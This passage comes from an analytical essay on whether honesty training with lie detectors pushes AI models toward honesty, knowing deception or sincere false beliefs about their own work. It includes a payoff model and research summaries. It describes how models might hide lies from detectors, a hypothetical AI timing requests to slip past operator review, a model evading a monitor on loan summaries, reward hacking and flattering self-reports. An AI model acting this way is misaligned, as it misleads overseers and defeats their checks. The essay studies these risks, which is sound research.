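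A false self-belief can do damage. A coding agent that wrongly believes all 200 tests passed may build the next feature on broken code. People may be harmed in a similar way. In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, students who overrated themselves early in their course also tended to overestimate their peers' grades, though not their ranks, and so may have been easier to deceive. A temporary delusion like the one Evans and colleagues describe would avoid most of the damage, because the system would hold the false belief only while it was reporting. The belief may also do little harm if a training task ends with the final report, because the agent never has to work with the code it has misjudged.

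*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI programs that design their successors. It assumes that capability and deception each add to a program's success and vary independently, so deception does not make a program less capable. Under these assumptions, selection optimises both. The assumption of independence is more plausible for deceiving others than for self-deception, because an agent relies on its beliefs about its work to do that work.

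### An illustrative payoff model

A small model shows how the premises fit together. It is only an illustration, its numbers are invented, and its letters have different meanings from those in the job applicant's case. Let $a$ be the gain from a flattering report, compared with an unflattering truth that pays 0. A detector catches a lie with probability $p$, for a penalty of $L$. Someone checks the report against the facts with probability $q$, and a false report that fails this check costs $M$. Holding the false belief costs $c$. The average payoffs are then

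$$\text{Unflattering truth}: \ 0$$

$$\text{Lie}: \ a - pL - qM$$

$$\text{Sincere falsehood}: \ a - c - qM$$

The model assumes that the detector never flags a statement the speaker believes, and that a check against the facts always exposes a false report, whether or not it was a lie. The table uses $a = 1$, $L = 4$, $c = 0.3$ and $M = 4$.

| Chance that a lie is caught ($p$) | Chance of a check against the facts ($q$) | Unflattering truth | Lie | Sincere falsehood | Pays best |
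|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Lie |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.7 | Sincere falsehood |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.4 | 0.3 | Sincere falsehood |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.8 | −0.1 | Unflattering truth |

With no checks against the facts, the sincere falsehood gets more reward than the lie once the detector catches more than 7.5% of lies. Once it catches more than 25%, lying gets less reward than admitting the truth. A developer who compared only those two options would expect training to produce honesty, overlooking the sincere falsehood, which still gets a reward of 0.7. Even a detector that catches every lie doesn't reduce that reward, because a sincere speaker has no disbelief to detect.

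With checks against the facts, honesty is rewarded most once $q$ exceeds 0.175, when $p$ is 0.5. This threshold depends on a harsh penalty for false reports, even sincere ones. If developers decide to be more forgiving of honest mistakes and reduce the penalty for a sincere falsehood from 4 to 1, the sincere falsehood is rewarded more than honesty until $q$ reaches 0.7. Von Hippel and Trivers thought self-deceivers would likewise receive milder punishment, and here it results from a policy that many people would consider fair.

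Cundy and Gleave's rewards fit the same form. Subtracting the truthful answer's reward of 1 from each gives $a = 1$ and $L = 3$. If the detector caught half of all lies, a lie would average −0.5, while a sincere falsehood that the detector missed would receive 1, minus any reward lost elsewhere because of the false belief.

A model could also keep its true belief and learn to hide the lie from the detector. If hiding costs $e$ and always works, the hidden lie pays $a - e - qM$. With $e = 0.1$ and no checks against the facts, this is 0.9, which beats the sincere falsehood's 0.7. The false belief therefore has to be cheaper than hiding, as well as cheaper than the expected penalty for an ordinary lie. It pays best only when

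$$c < pL, \qquad c < e \qquad \text{and} \qquad c < a - qM$$

A lie may not be hard to hide from a detector. Cundy and Gleave give examples in which a trained model's answers were technically false, but evasive wording or partial truths substantially lowered the detector's estimate of how likely they were to be lies. An agent that can say "the suite completed successfully" without setting off the detector has little need to believe that the four tests passed.

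In evolutionary theory, *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs* (Ramírez and Marshall, 2015) had already concluded that whether self-deception evolves depends on the costs. For AI, the costs may also differ between subjects. If developers often check whether the tests passed but rarely check the agent's reasons for skipping them, the same training would favour accurate beliefs about the tests and flattering beliefs about the reasons.

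False self-beliefs that survive honesty training only where nobody checks would be hard to discover. *Errors, Lies, and Self-Deception*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, contrasts ordinary errors with a spy's conduct. A product that has worked in ten field tests will probably work for its first customer, but a possible spy who has been reliable ten times may still betray you when it matters, because spies can choose their moment. The false beliefs would be more like the spy, even though no one had planned them, so a good record on the checked questions would be less reassuring than it seemed.

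### Whether training would work like evolution

The payoff model ranks outcomes, but it doesn't show that training would reach the highest-ranked one, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the AI actually produces.

Suppose the coding agent answers the question about the tests four times, giving two admissions, one lie that the detector catches and one sincere falsehood that it lets through. Ignoring the harm that the false belief does elsewhere, the payoffs above give rewards of 0, 0, −3 and 1, which average −0.5. The sincere falsehood is 1.5 above the average, each admission is 0.5 above it, and the lie is 2.5 below it. The update therefore favours the sincere falsehood most strongly.

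If the agent instead never believes the flattering answer, the fourth answer is another lie that the detector catches. The average falls to −1.5, which puts each admission 1.5 above it, so the same rewards train the agent to admit the truth. The outcome therefore depends on whether the agent sometimes overrates its work before training begins, or starts to during training.

Evolution selects among inherited differences between individuals. If some people are slightly more prone to believing their own boasts, and this helps them leave more descendants, the tendency can spread over many generations. Reinforcement learning compares different answers from the same model and calculates each adjustment from their scores, so it doesn't depend on chance mutations. It could therefore produce a false belief much faster, if a small adjustment is enough to change what the model believes and not just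 what it says.

In this respect, training is closer to learning within a lifetime than to natural selection, so it matters less here whether human self-deception evolved. If people instead learned it by finding that they were more persuasive when they believed what they said, rewards for persuasion would still have produced false beliefs.

The thing that varies can also be text, such as an agent's instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete for contracts by describing their services to a client, a language model that couldn't see their true abilities. Each agent then reflected on how the bidding had gone and rewrote its own instructions. Some agents received no guidance for this, some were guided toward honesty and others toward misleading the client. The researchers then compared each agent's assessment of its own statements with that of an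 auditor who knew the facts. Agents in the first two groups recognised all of their own falsehoods. Among agents guided toward deception, those using Gemini and Qwen, two of the six models, recognised 67% and 70% of theirs respectively.

Ying and colleagues call this self-deception, but the result only weakly supports the argument about training. The agents' weights never changed, and an agent that describes a false bid as a strategic necessity may be making an excuse it doesn't believe. The auditor also had no influence on who won, so the agents weren't under pressure from a lie detector. Guidance that encouraged them to mislead lowered their self-recognition.

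Evolution and training also differ in what they select for. Natural selection acts on survival and reproduction over a whole life, so a person's false belief about their own strength or skill has many chances to cause harm. Training may score only a few minutes of work and a report, which gives a false belief fewer chances to do harm. However, developers can score accuracy directly, which evolution cannot do. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* notes that replacing human judgement with objective criteria could remove the pressure to evolve deception aimed at human evaluators, though systems might still exploit flaws in the criteria. Scoring accuracy directly corresponds to a higher $q$ in the payoff model, and is easier to arrange for a test suite than for a question about an agent's motives.

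The signs of lying also differ between people and language models. In people they include nervousness and cognitive load. *The evolution of deception* simulates a group in which nobody punishes deception and this load is its only disadvantage. The simulation assumes that the load increases with group size. In *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, participants reported less mental load when they deceived themselves than when they deceived someone else. It is unclear whether lying takes any comparable effort for a language model. A model's lies are more likely to be revealed by contradictions, by a plan to mislead in the reasoning before its answer, or by internal activity that resembles the activity behind known lies.

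Human listeners can't inspect a speaker's internal activity in this way, and they are poor at spotting lies, so a human liar has only a modest incentive to believe the lie. A good detector could put models under much stronger pressure to believe what they say than people ever faced. But the detector measures activity that usually accompanies disbelief, and a model might be able to change that activity without changing what it believes.

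## The case that training yields honesty or knowing deception instead

Honesty training might work, leaving a model that believes the truth about itself and says so, or the model might keep lying and learn to hide it. Several arguments suggest that training is more likely to end in one of these two ways than in a false self-belief.

### Honesty as the easiest policy to learn

The coding agent can't repair a failing test without registering that it fails. If its internal activity already represents that fact, the agent only has to put it into words to report honestly. To lie, it must also work out when to do so and what to say instead. To form a false belief about itself, it needs some process that distorts what it has registered.

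Some evidence suggests that models represent the truth even when they don't state it. *Representation Engineering* (2023) tested whether models that repeat common misconceptions have the right answer but fail to give it, and the results suggested that models track correctness internally. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that a direction in models' internal activity corresponding to truthfulness stayed highly similar after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Neither result concerns what models represent about themselves, and they may represent those truths less clearly.

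Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes many researchers' hope that an AI trained on questions people can reliably answer will keep answering honestly when people can no longer check, because honesty is a natural policy to learn. But predicting what a person would say also scores well in training, and Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour it. The training answers may contain predictable errors, which an AI would reproduce by predicting people but not by answering honestly. And an AI whose work already involves predicting people can reuse that ability, whereas answering honestly may require it to learn from scratch how to translate its own representations into words.

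In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond and could replace it with a convincing fake. If the AI has learned to predict human answers, it will report that the diamond is safe even after a swap, because a person watching the camera would think so. The AI knows the diamond is gone, so this is much closer to knowing deception than to a false belief. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases where predicting people is much simpler and faster for the AI than honestly translating what it knows into answers, so simplicity could favour either policy.

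Suppose raters misjudge 5 of every 100 reports in a predictable way. An honest agent that knows the facts satisfies them 95 times. An agent that predicts and matches their judgements satisfies them 100 times, as does one that sincerely shares their mistakes. The scores therefore penalise honesty without favouring either knowing deception or sincere error. A lie detector that caught only knowing deception would favour sincere error.

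*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses idealised agents that adapt optimally to any change in their environment. It proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent ends up giving the answers the evaluator believes. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, feedback that depends only on behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent. This doesn't make honesty unlikely, but something besides the feedback, such as simplicity, would have to favour it.

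### Why deceptive answers may be less stable

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, provide more direct evidence that honesty is a default. They gave models dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option, such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a colleague's analysis. They also varied how much the model would lose by being honest, in this case from a $1,000 raise to a $100,000 one. When the models answered at once, they chose honesty about 80% of the time, though less often as the potential loss grew. They were more likely to choose honesty if they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased honesty further. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

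The content of the reasoning didn't fully explain the change. The researchers gave a second model the reasoning of Gemma, a Google model, with the final decision removed, and asked it to predict what Gemma would recommend. It was right about 97% of the time when Gemma recommended honesty, but about 53% of the time when Gemma recommended deception, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of a model's internal space, so that many kinds of disturbance push the model out of them.

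They tested this by rewording the dilemmas, sampling fresh answers and adding random noise to the models' internal activity. All three flipped deceptive answers more often than honest ones. They also traced paths between the internal states behind pairs of matching answers. In one version of Gemma, the answer stayed the same along all 192 paths between honest states, but along only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. In a smaller model from the Qwen family, they found a slight difference, and only when they added noise.

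If lies are this fragile, a model that varies its answers during training will often give honest ones by chance, so reinforcement learning will have more honest answers to strengthen. But a sincere falsehood might be just as stable as any other sincere statement. The experiment didn't test beliefs, and the models were advising people rather than reporting on their own work. The models had also all gone through post-training, and Yuan and colleagues ask whether that training makes deceptive states fragile. If it does, the fragility is a result of training, not an independent reason to expect training to succeed.

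### The cost of a false belief

An agent that builds on code it has misjudged does worse work. So if training rewards the work as well as the report, it should push the agent's beliefs back toward the truth.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that false beliefs can spread to other tasks. They trained a version of Llama, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then gave the model tasks where the claim was relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Across 24 false claims, the trained models often relied on the claim in such tasks, except where it was blatantly false. If a coding agent's false belief about its tests spread in the same way, it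 would cause damage that training could penalise.

Friedl and colleagues make the link between capability and truth precise. They call an answer honest if, by the agent's own estimate, no other answer is more probable. For a question about some fact $Y$, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every alternative } y'$$

where $\Pr_A$ is the agent's own estimate of probability and $o$ is what it observes. They prove that, in suitable environments, if an agent has enough information and is capable enough, its best guesses are always correct. Its honest answers are then exactly the truthful ones, which would rule out sincere falsehoods. However, they assume that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. A coding agent that sees four failures in a log and comes to believe that everything passed violates this assumption,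 so the proof doesn't cover it.

Defenders of the self-deception argument can reply that the error need not spread if the agent holds the false belief only while it reports, or only about its reasons for skipping the tests. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs could vary with the setting. A model they had trained to believe in a false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. However, claims that contradicted basic science, as this one did, were the hardest to implant. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that whether a belief holds across contexts depends mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it. A belief about motives, which the agent rarely needs in its work, may therefore be easier to confine than a belief about code.

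Confined beliefs may be weaker, however. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training models to accept false facts placed in a marked part of the prompt, which ties each belief to a particular context. These beliefs were stronger than those produced by prompting alone, but they gave way more easily under pushback than beliefs trained directly into the model. This weakness may not matter during training, because a rater who only scores a report doesn't push back.

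### Changing the report without changing the belief

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, so it may settle on the smallest change that earns the reward. If it takes less change to alter what the model says than what it believes, training will tend to produce knowing deception before self-deception.

Some studies of fine-tuning support this. *TuCo* (2025) describes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found in artificial tasks that fine-tuning formed "wrappers" around abilities the model already had. These wrappers usually occupied a small part of the network, and a little more fine-tuning removed them. Du likewise found that post-training didn't change where models stored facts, although it did develop some new representations of knowledge. An agent with a wrapper around its reports would report different things but keep its earlier beliefs.

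Slocum and colleagues also found it harder to change what a model believes than what it says. Persuasive prompts led the model to use a false claim, but it often abandoned the claim when challenged. Direct edits to its stored facts rarely produced a coherent belief, while training on tens of thousands of documents worked much better.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a process that is harder to classify. They studied questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once a user stated a mistaken opinion. In a small version of Llama, a few attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) carried the opinion forward before the model retrieved its answer. Disabling those heads removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected the model's accuracy when the user stated no opinion.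 In two other models, the signal was spread across more heads.

The model still had the knowledge, as the smallest-change argument predicts. But the user's opinion biased the retrieval, so the components that normally retrieve the right answer retrieved the user's instead. The opinion didn't replace a correct answer at the last moment, so this looks less like a lie than like the biased handling of evidence in Mele's account of self-deception. A small change early in the process can apparently affect what a model treats as the answer, as well as what it says.

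The smallest change might not leave beliefs alone, for two further reasons. First, plausible falsehoods are easier to implant than blatant ones. A model has learned little that contradicts "I check my work carefully", whereas "All 200 tests passed" contradicts a log that the agent has just read. Second, the change must earn the reward, and a wrapper that alters only the agent's words won't get past a lie detector that reads internal activity. Training would then need a larger change, either to hide the disbelief or to remove it.

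### Why a capable agent might deceive knowingly

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that a sufficiently smart AI with a goal its developers didn't intend should at least consider scheming. It could pretend to share their goal until it had what it wanted. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* likewise says there are straightforward reasons to expect powerful AI to deceive deliberately at least some of the time, unless developers take specific steps to prevent it.

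Knowing deception has practical advantages for such an agent. If it knows that the four tests failed, it can avoid the broken code, lie only to people who are unlikely to check, and confess if someone produces the log. A self-deceived agent can't choose when to lie or confess. The better an agent understands itself and its situation, the more it loses by deceiving itself. On this view, self-deception would be at most a temporary feature of less capable models.

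But an agent can understand its task much better than it understands itself. It needs to know whether the tests fail, but it can finish the job without knowing why it skipped them. Even when developers deliberately connect a system's statements to its inner workings, the statements may cover only part of those workings. Meta built CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, to state its current plans truthfully, but that is much narrower than knowing its own motives.

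Honesty training may also work against self-knowledge, since an accurate self-model could lower the reward of an agent that lies. More capable agents may be better at hiding their disbelief, but also at finding respectable reasons for what they did and believing those reasons. The argument for knowing deception is therefore strong when an agent lies about facts it needs for planning, and much weaker when it misstates its motives.

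### Deep deceptiveness

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses the term "deep deceptiveness" for a form of deception in which the agent neither lies nor believes something false about itself. In his example, an AI designs experiments for a human-run biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it so heavily against deception that it shuts down any thought that might lead to deception.

The AI notices that long instructions cause delays, and estimates a more than 1% chance that its latest batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. In fact, the delays occur because people stop to inspect long instructions. The AI can't pursue this explanation, since thinking about how people review its work is a step toward evading the review. But it can still treat the delay like any other obstacle. It looks for patterns, and when this stalls, it restates the problem as an abstract network and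 searches for a solution. The network includes how carefully each operator tends to check, though the AI no longer treats this as a fact about people it might deceive. The solution it finds is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen smaller requests first.

Soares says the story is fanciful and rests his case on a more general point. Deceiving the operators would help the AI with its task, and a system that is good at exploiting useful facts will tend to find ways to exploit this fact. Developers can train the AI to avoid obviously deceptive thoughts, but they can't easily train away its ability to look at a problem from another angle, because it needs that ability for its work.

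The AI hasn't lied in the ordinary sense, because it hasn't asserted anything it disbelieves. It also doesn't need a false belief about itself. It believes, correctly, that its timing will reduce delays, and it lacks the thought that it is evading review. But if someone asked about its reasons and it sincerely answered, "I was avoiding a delay, and it had nothing to do with your review," it would be stating a false belief about itself, and a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag the answer.

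A participant in the discussion of Soares's argument suggested how training could encourage such blind spots. Training that penalises thoughts about deception may also discourage the AI from asking whether its plan is deceptive, because asking involves the same thoughts. He compared this to confirmation bias, in which people avoid considering how they might be wrong. But in Soares's story, the AI eventually notices that some of its thoughts keep failing and begins to investigate. If it worked out why those thoughts were blocked and then evaded the blocks, it would be deceiving people knowingly.

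The same participant thought that training might instead make an AI want to be honest and endorse that desire on reflection. Such an AI would use its intelligence to find and avoid subtle forms of deception. A sceptic answered that the concept of deception is much harder to convey through rewards than a concrete engineering goal, so the AI would be more likely to treat its trained aversions as obstacles. Neither had experiments to settle the question.

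### Whether false convictions would be noticed

One reply to the self-deception argument, made in the comments on *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment*, was that people would notice an honest AI's bad convictions. Sincerity does make them easier to notice, because a sincere agent has no reason to hide evidence or adjust its story. Developers can ask what it believes and compare the answer with the facts, whereas they must first get a lying agent to say what it believes.

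The reply is less convincing when the false belief concerns the agent's own reliability. Suppose the coding agent sincerely says that nobody needs to double-check its test reports, when one in ten is wrong. A reliable agent could say the same thing, and the statement may reduce the checking that would show it is false. If a developer checks 20 reports at random, the chance of finding at least one error is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If the developer trusts the agent's statement and checks only 5, the chance drops to about 41%.

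More checking solves this problem if the errors are spread evenly and the developer can recognise them, but not if they occur only where nobody can check, as may happen with the agent's reasons. Discovering a false belief may also not be enough to correct it. Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue against the implanted beliefs over several turns, and the trained models often defended them by citing details from the invented documents. An honest AI with a false view of its own reliability could therefore remain in use for a long time.

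### Observations that would separate the outcomes

The competing arguments make different predictions about what happens when developers train the coding agent with a lie detector.

| Observation | If training produces honesty | If it produces knowing deception | If it produces a false self-belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer about the tests when it gains nothing by flattering itself | Admits the four failures | Often admits the four failures | Still says that all tests passed |
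| Its later work on the code | Avoids relying on the untested parts | Avoids relying on the untested parts | Relies on them, unless the belief is confined to the report |
| Mistakes that remain in its reports | Flattering about as often as unflattering | Mostly flattering | Mostly flattering |
| Effect of a better lie detector, with no extra checks against the facts | Little change | Fewer lies, or better-hidden ones | False reports continue or increase |

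The effect of improving the detector is the most informative, because this is where the payoff model differs most from what developers usually expect. If false reports fell, and independent checks confirmed the fall, that would count against the self-deception argument. If false reports continued, the agent might be hiding its disbelief or might have none, and its later work could help show which. For example, an agent that says the tests passed but carefully avoids the code they cover is probably lying.

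That test can't distinguish self-deception from lying if the false belief lasts only while the agent writes its report. An agent that treats the tests as failed while it works and as passed while it reports would behave just like a skilled liar. The two sides would then disagree about whether something the agent takes to be true only while reporting counts as a belief.

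## Whether models have beliefs about themselves that training can change

The argument that honesty training favours self-deception, and most of the replies to it, assume that a model has beliefs about itself. A sceptic can reject that assumption. If someone asks the coding agent whether it is careful, its answer may depend on the wording of the question, the earlier instructions and the character it is playing. If nothing constant underlies those answers, the agent has no self-belief for training to distort, and training would only change which reports it gives in which settings.

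Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind give detailed grounds for this kind of doubt in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They want to detect strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector requires examples that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest. But each label depends on claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which researchers rarely have enough evidence to settle. The same problem arises with animals. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One way to find out is to see what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical.

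Their example from AI is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a reflex for describing some nationalities harshly, and the summaries would look the same either way. The coding agent's "Yes, all tests pass" could likewise be a phrase it has learned to put at the end of a report. The statement would then express no belief about the tests, so it would be neither a lie nor a sincere falsehood.

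Role-play makes beliefs even harder to identify. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, said they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. Gemini may not have been trying to mislead anyone.

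The researchers also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. This time Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim, whereas telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The researchers think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about its identity. This supports the sceptic's view, because a belief that one sentence can replace was hardly settled. But it also supports the self-deception argument, which requires only that a false self-belief last as long as the report.

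### Ascribing beliefs by use

The usual reply to the sceptic is that we ascribe beliefs to people and animals from their behaviour, without first settling what a belief is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) take a similar approach in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They use "belief" as shorthand for the results of certain tests, and don't claim that a model literally has beliefs.

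Two criteria from Evans and colleagues make the reply more precise. An ascribed belief should predict the system's competent behaviour, and it should correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. They limit the first criterion to competent behaviour because no belief is needed to explain the nonsense a system produces when it malfunctions. The second criterion excludes beliefs that fit the behaviour only by coincidence.

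By the first criterion, the coding agent's report is weaker evidence of what it believes than its later work on the code covered by the four skipped tests. To apply the second criterion, a researcher could look for internal activity that represents the failures and then alter it. If this changed both the report and the later work, the researcher would have good reason to call the representation a belief. If only the report changed, the representation might affect only what the agent says.

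An agent's reasoning is often good evidence of what it believes about its work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined agents that cheated when a test conflicted with the specification. In 454 of 467 cheating episodes (97%), two AI judges agreed that the agent's reasoning showed it had recognised the conflict. The evidence was less clear in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Its judges labelled 681 runs as reward hacking, meaning that the agent scored well without doing the intended task. In 59.3% of these runs, the agent identified a specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 42.7%, it identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. An agent that does this clearly has a correct belief about what it did, but may be mistaken about whether it was legitimate.

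The criteria are harder to apply to a self-belief such as "I check my work carefully." An agent that believed this should expect to do well on hidden tests and should turn down an offer of a quick review. If it called itself careful but accepted every such offer, its choices would suggest that it didn't believe what it said. But the criteria cover only competent behaviour, and it's unclear whether a model is competent at describing itself. If its self-descriptions are mostly stock phrases, a false one is little evidence of what it believes, so it matters whether models know anything about themselves.

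### What models know about themselves

Some of the best evidence that models have beliefs about themselves, and that training can change them, comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and the models could then describe it themselves. A model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure." It couldn't have copied this sentence from the training examples, which contained only code.

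In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether such self-reports track a model's behaviour as it changes and then changes back. They trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Training on such narrow data can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, harmfulness and self-rated misalignment had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

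On average, the trivia models' ratings of their own misalignment fell more than their harmfulness did. After the harmful training, the models scored 0.71 for harmfulness and 0.62 for self-rated misalignment, both on scales from 0 to 1. The corrective training lowered these scores to 0.43 and 0.14. The two scales measure different things, and the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten answers, so the difference at any one stage means little. But the difference grew from 0.09 to 0.29, so the self-ratings became more flattering relative to the models' behavior. Much of the remaining harmfulness was in the two smaller models, which described themselves as reformed while they were still partly harmful.

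A model might produce accurate self-reports by reasoning about its training or outputs, as an outside observer could. Researchers therefore also look for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an observer with the same behavioural data would lack. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They predicted it better than other models trained on the same data did, and they adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed. It cites a study of models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A model's judgements matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned.

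*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training models to predict their own tendency to agree made their predictions much more accurate, but also changed the tendency. This complicates any attempt to train self-knowledge, because a self-report can become more or less accurate when the behaviour changes, even if the model's self-knowledge stays the same. For example, training a coding agent to say that it is careful might make it more careful.

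### Introspection and its failures

The most direct experiments change a model's internal activity and test whether the model can detect the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses concept injection, which adds the activity associated with a concept while the model is running. If the model then reports that concept, the injected activity probably caused the report. The experiments showed that models can report their internal states accurately, but do so inconsistently.

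On this approach, introspection requires more than accuracy. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard type of language model, because its training taught it to say so. The state it reports must also cause the report through an internal process, so noticing something odd in its own earlier output doesn't count. The model must also represent the state as its own, and not merely convert an impulse to say "love" into the word "love". By these standards, a coding agent's claim to be careful could be true without being introspective.

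*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applied these four requirements. The researchers kept the visible text the same, changed the model's internal activity at different positions, and asked the model whether something had changed and where. They also found model components that influenced both parts of the answer. This is stronger evidence than a correct answer alone, because it shows part of how the internal change leads to the report.

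Other researchers doubt that such results show introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two kinds of experiment. In the first, models predict labels derived from their own internal activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input text did equally well. In the second, models detect tampering with their internal states, but they couldn't reliably distinguish this from changes to the input, so they may only have detected that something was unusual. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) likewise warns that what looked like self-awareness in earlier tests may have been a general shift in the models' answers. It found that models had only a partial ability to detect tampering, which depended on the layer that was changed.

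I think these criticisms are a serious problem for using a model as its own monitor, but they are much weaker evidence that models lack beliefs about themselves. A person can be convinced that they are a good driver without any special access to how they drive. Similarly, a model could have a stable view of its own reliability that guides its choices, even if it learned that view from human writing or from its training. Poor introspection would then make a false self-belief easier to keep, because the model would have little inside information to correct it with.

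### Self-reports that contradict behaviour

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found models whose self-reports were both false and flattering. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of narrow harmful data, then showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more. Copies trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. But when asked each question ten times, these three copies gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of questions respectively.

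The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The split between the two groups of models was similar but less sharp in a version of Llama.

This is close to the outcome that the self-deception argument predicts, and nobody intended it. But the models learned by imitating examples and were not rewarded for flattering self-reports. They also may not have formed any new belief about themselves. The original model had good reason to describe itself as aligned, and the trained models may have kept that description after their behaviour changed. A preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity fits this explanation. It found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment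 were represented almost independently, so training could change one and leave the other largely unchanged.

A separate self-assessment was less clear-cut. It averaged four ways of asking the models whether they were aligned, on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned). The three models that always chose the aligned description scored 0.28–0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A sceptic would point out that these models seem sure they are aligned in one test and less sure in the other, so perhaps neither result reveals a belief.

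*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found a similar tendency in models without harmful fine-tuning. The researchers showed each model two of its own responses, one of which a monitor had flagged as deceptive, and the models mostly said they would give the unflagged one. However, the models didn't know they had written both, and they may have picked whichever answer looked better, as people often do when they predict their own conduct.

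Other results suggest that what a model learns to say about itself can affect how it behaves, which is part of what we would expect of a belief. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used the self-reports of misaligned models as training data for other models. Training on these reports could make the other models at least as misaligned as training on the original harmful data did. Fine-tuning that confused a model about its identity could also make misalignment worse.

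### How deeply training can implant a belief

Much stronger evidence that training can change beliefs comes from experiments on beliefs about the world. Slocum and colleagues trained models on invented documents containing false claims, then measured how deeply the models believed them. They tested whether a model used a claim in related tasks, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements. They also sorted the claims by how plausible the model would have found them before training.

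The implanted beliefs survived a good deal of scrutiny. Telling the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles lowered their belief only slightly. Letting them reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (roughly, words or pieces of words), had no consistent effect. One model had been trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Its reasoning included the common advice to use 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

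The researchers trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probe usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it gave similar results for models that had only been given a persuasive prompt, and those models often dropped the claim when someone argued with them. Passing this kind of probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

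A harder test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted at once. The researchers trained probes specifically to tell the implanted falsehoods from true statements, and tested each probe on a claim left out of its training.

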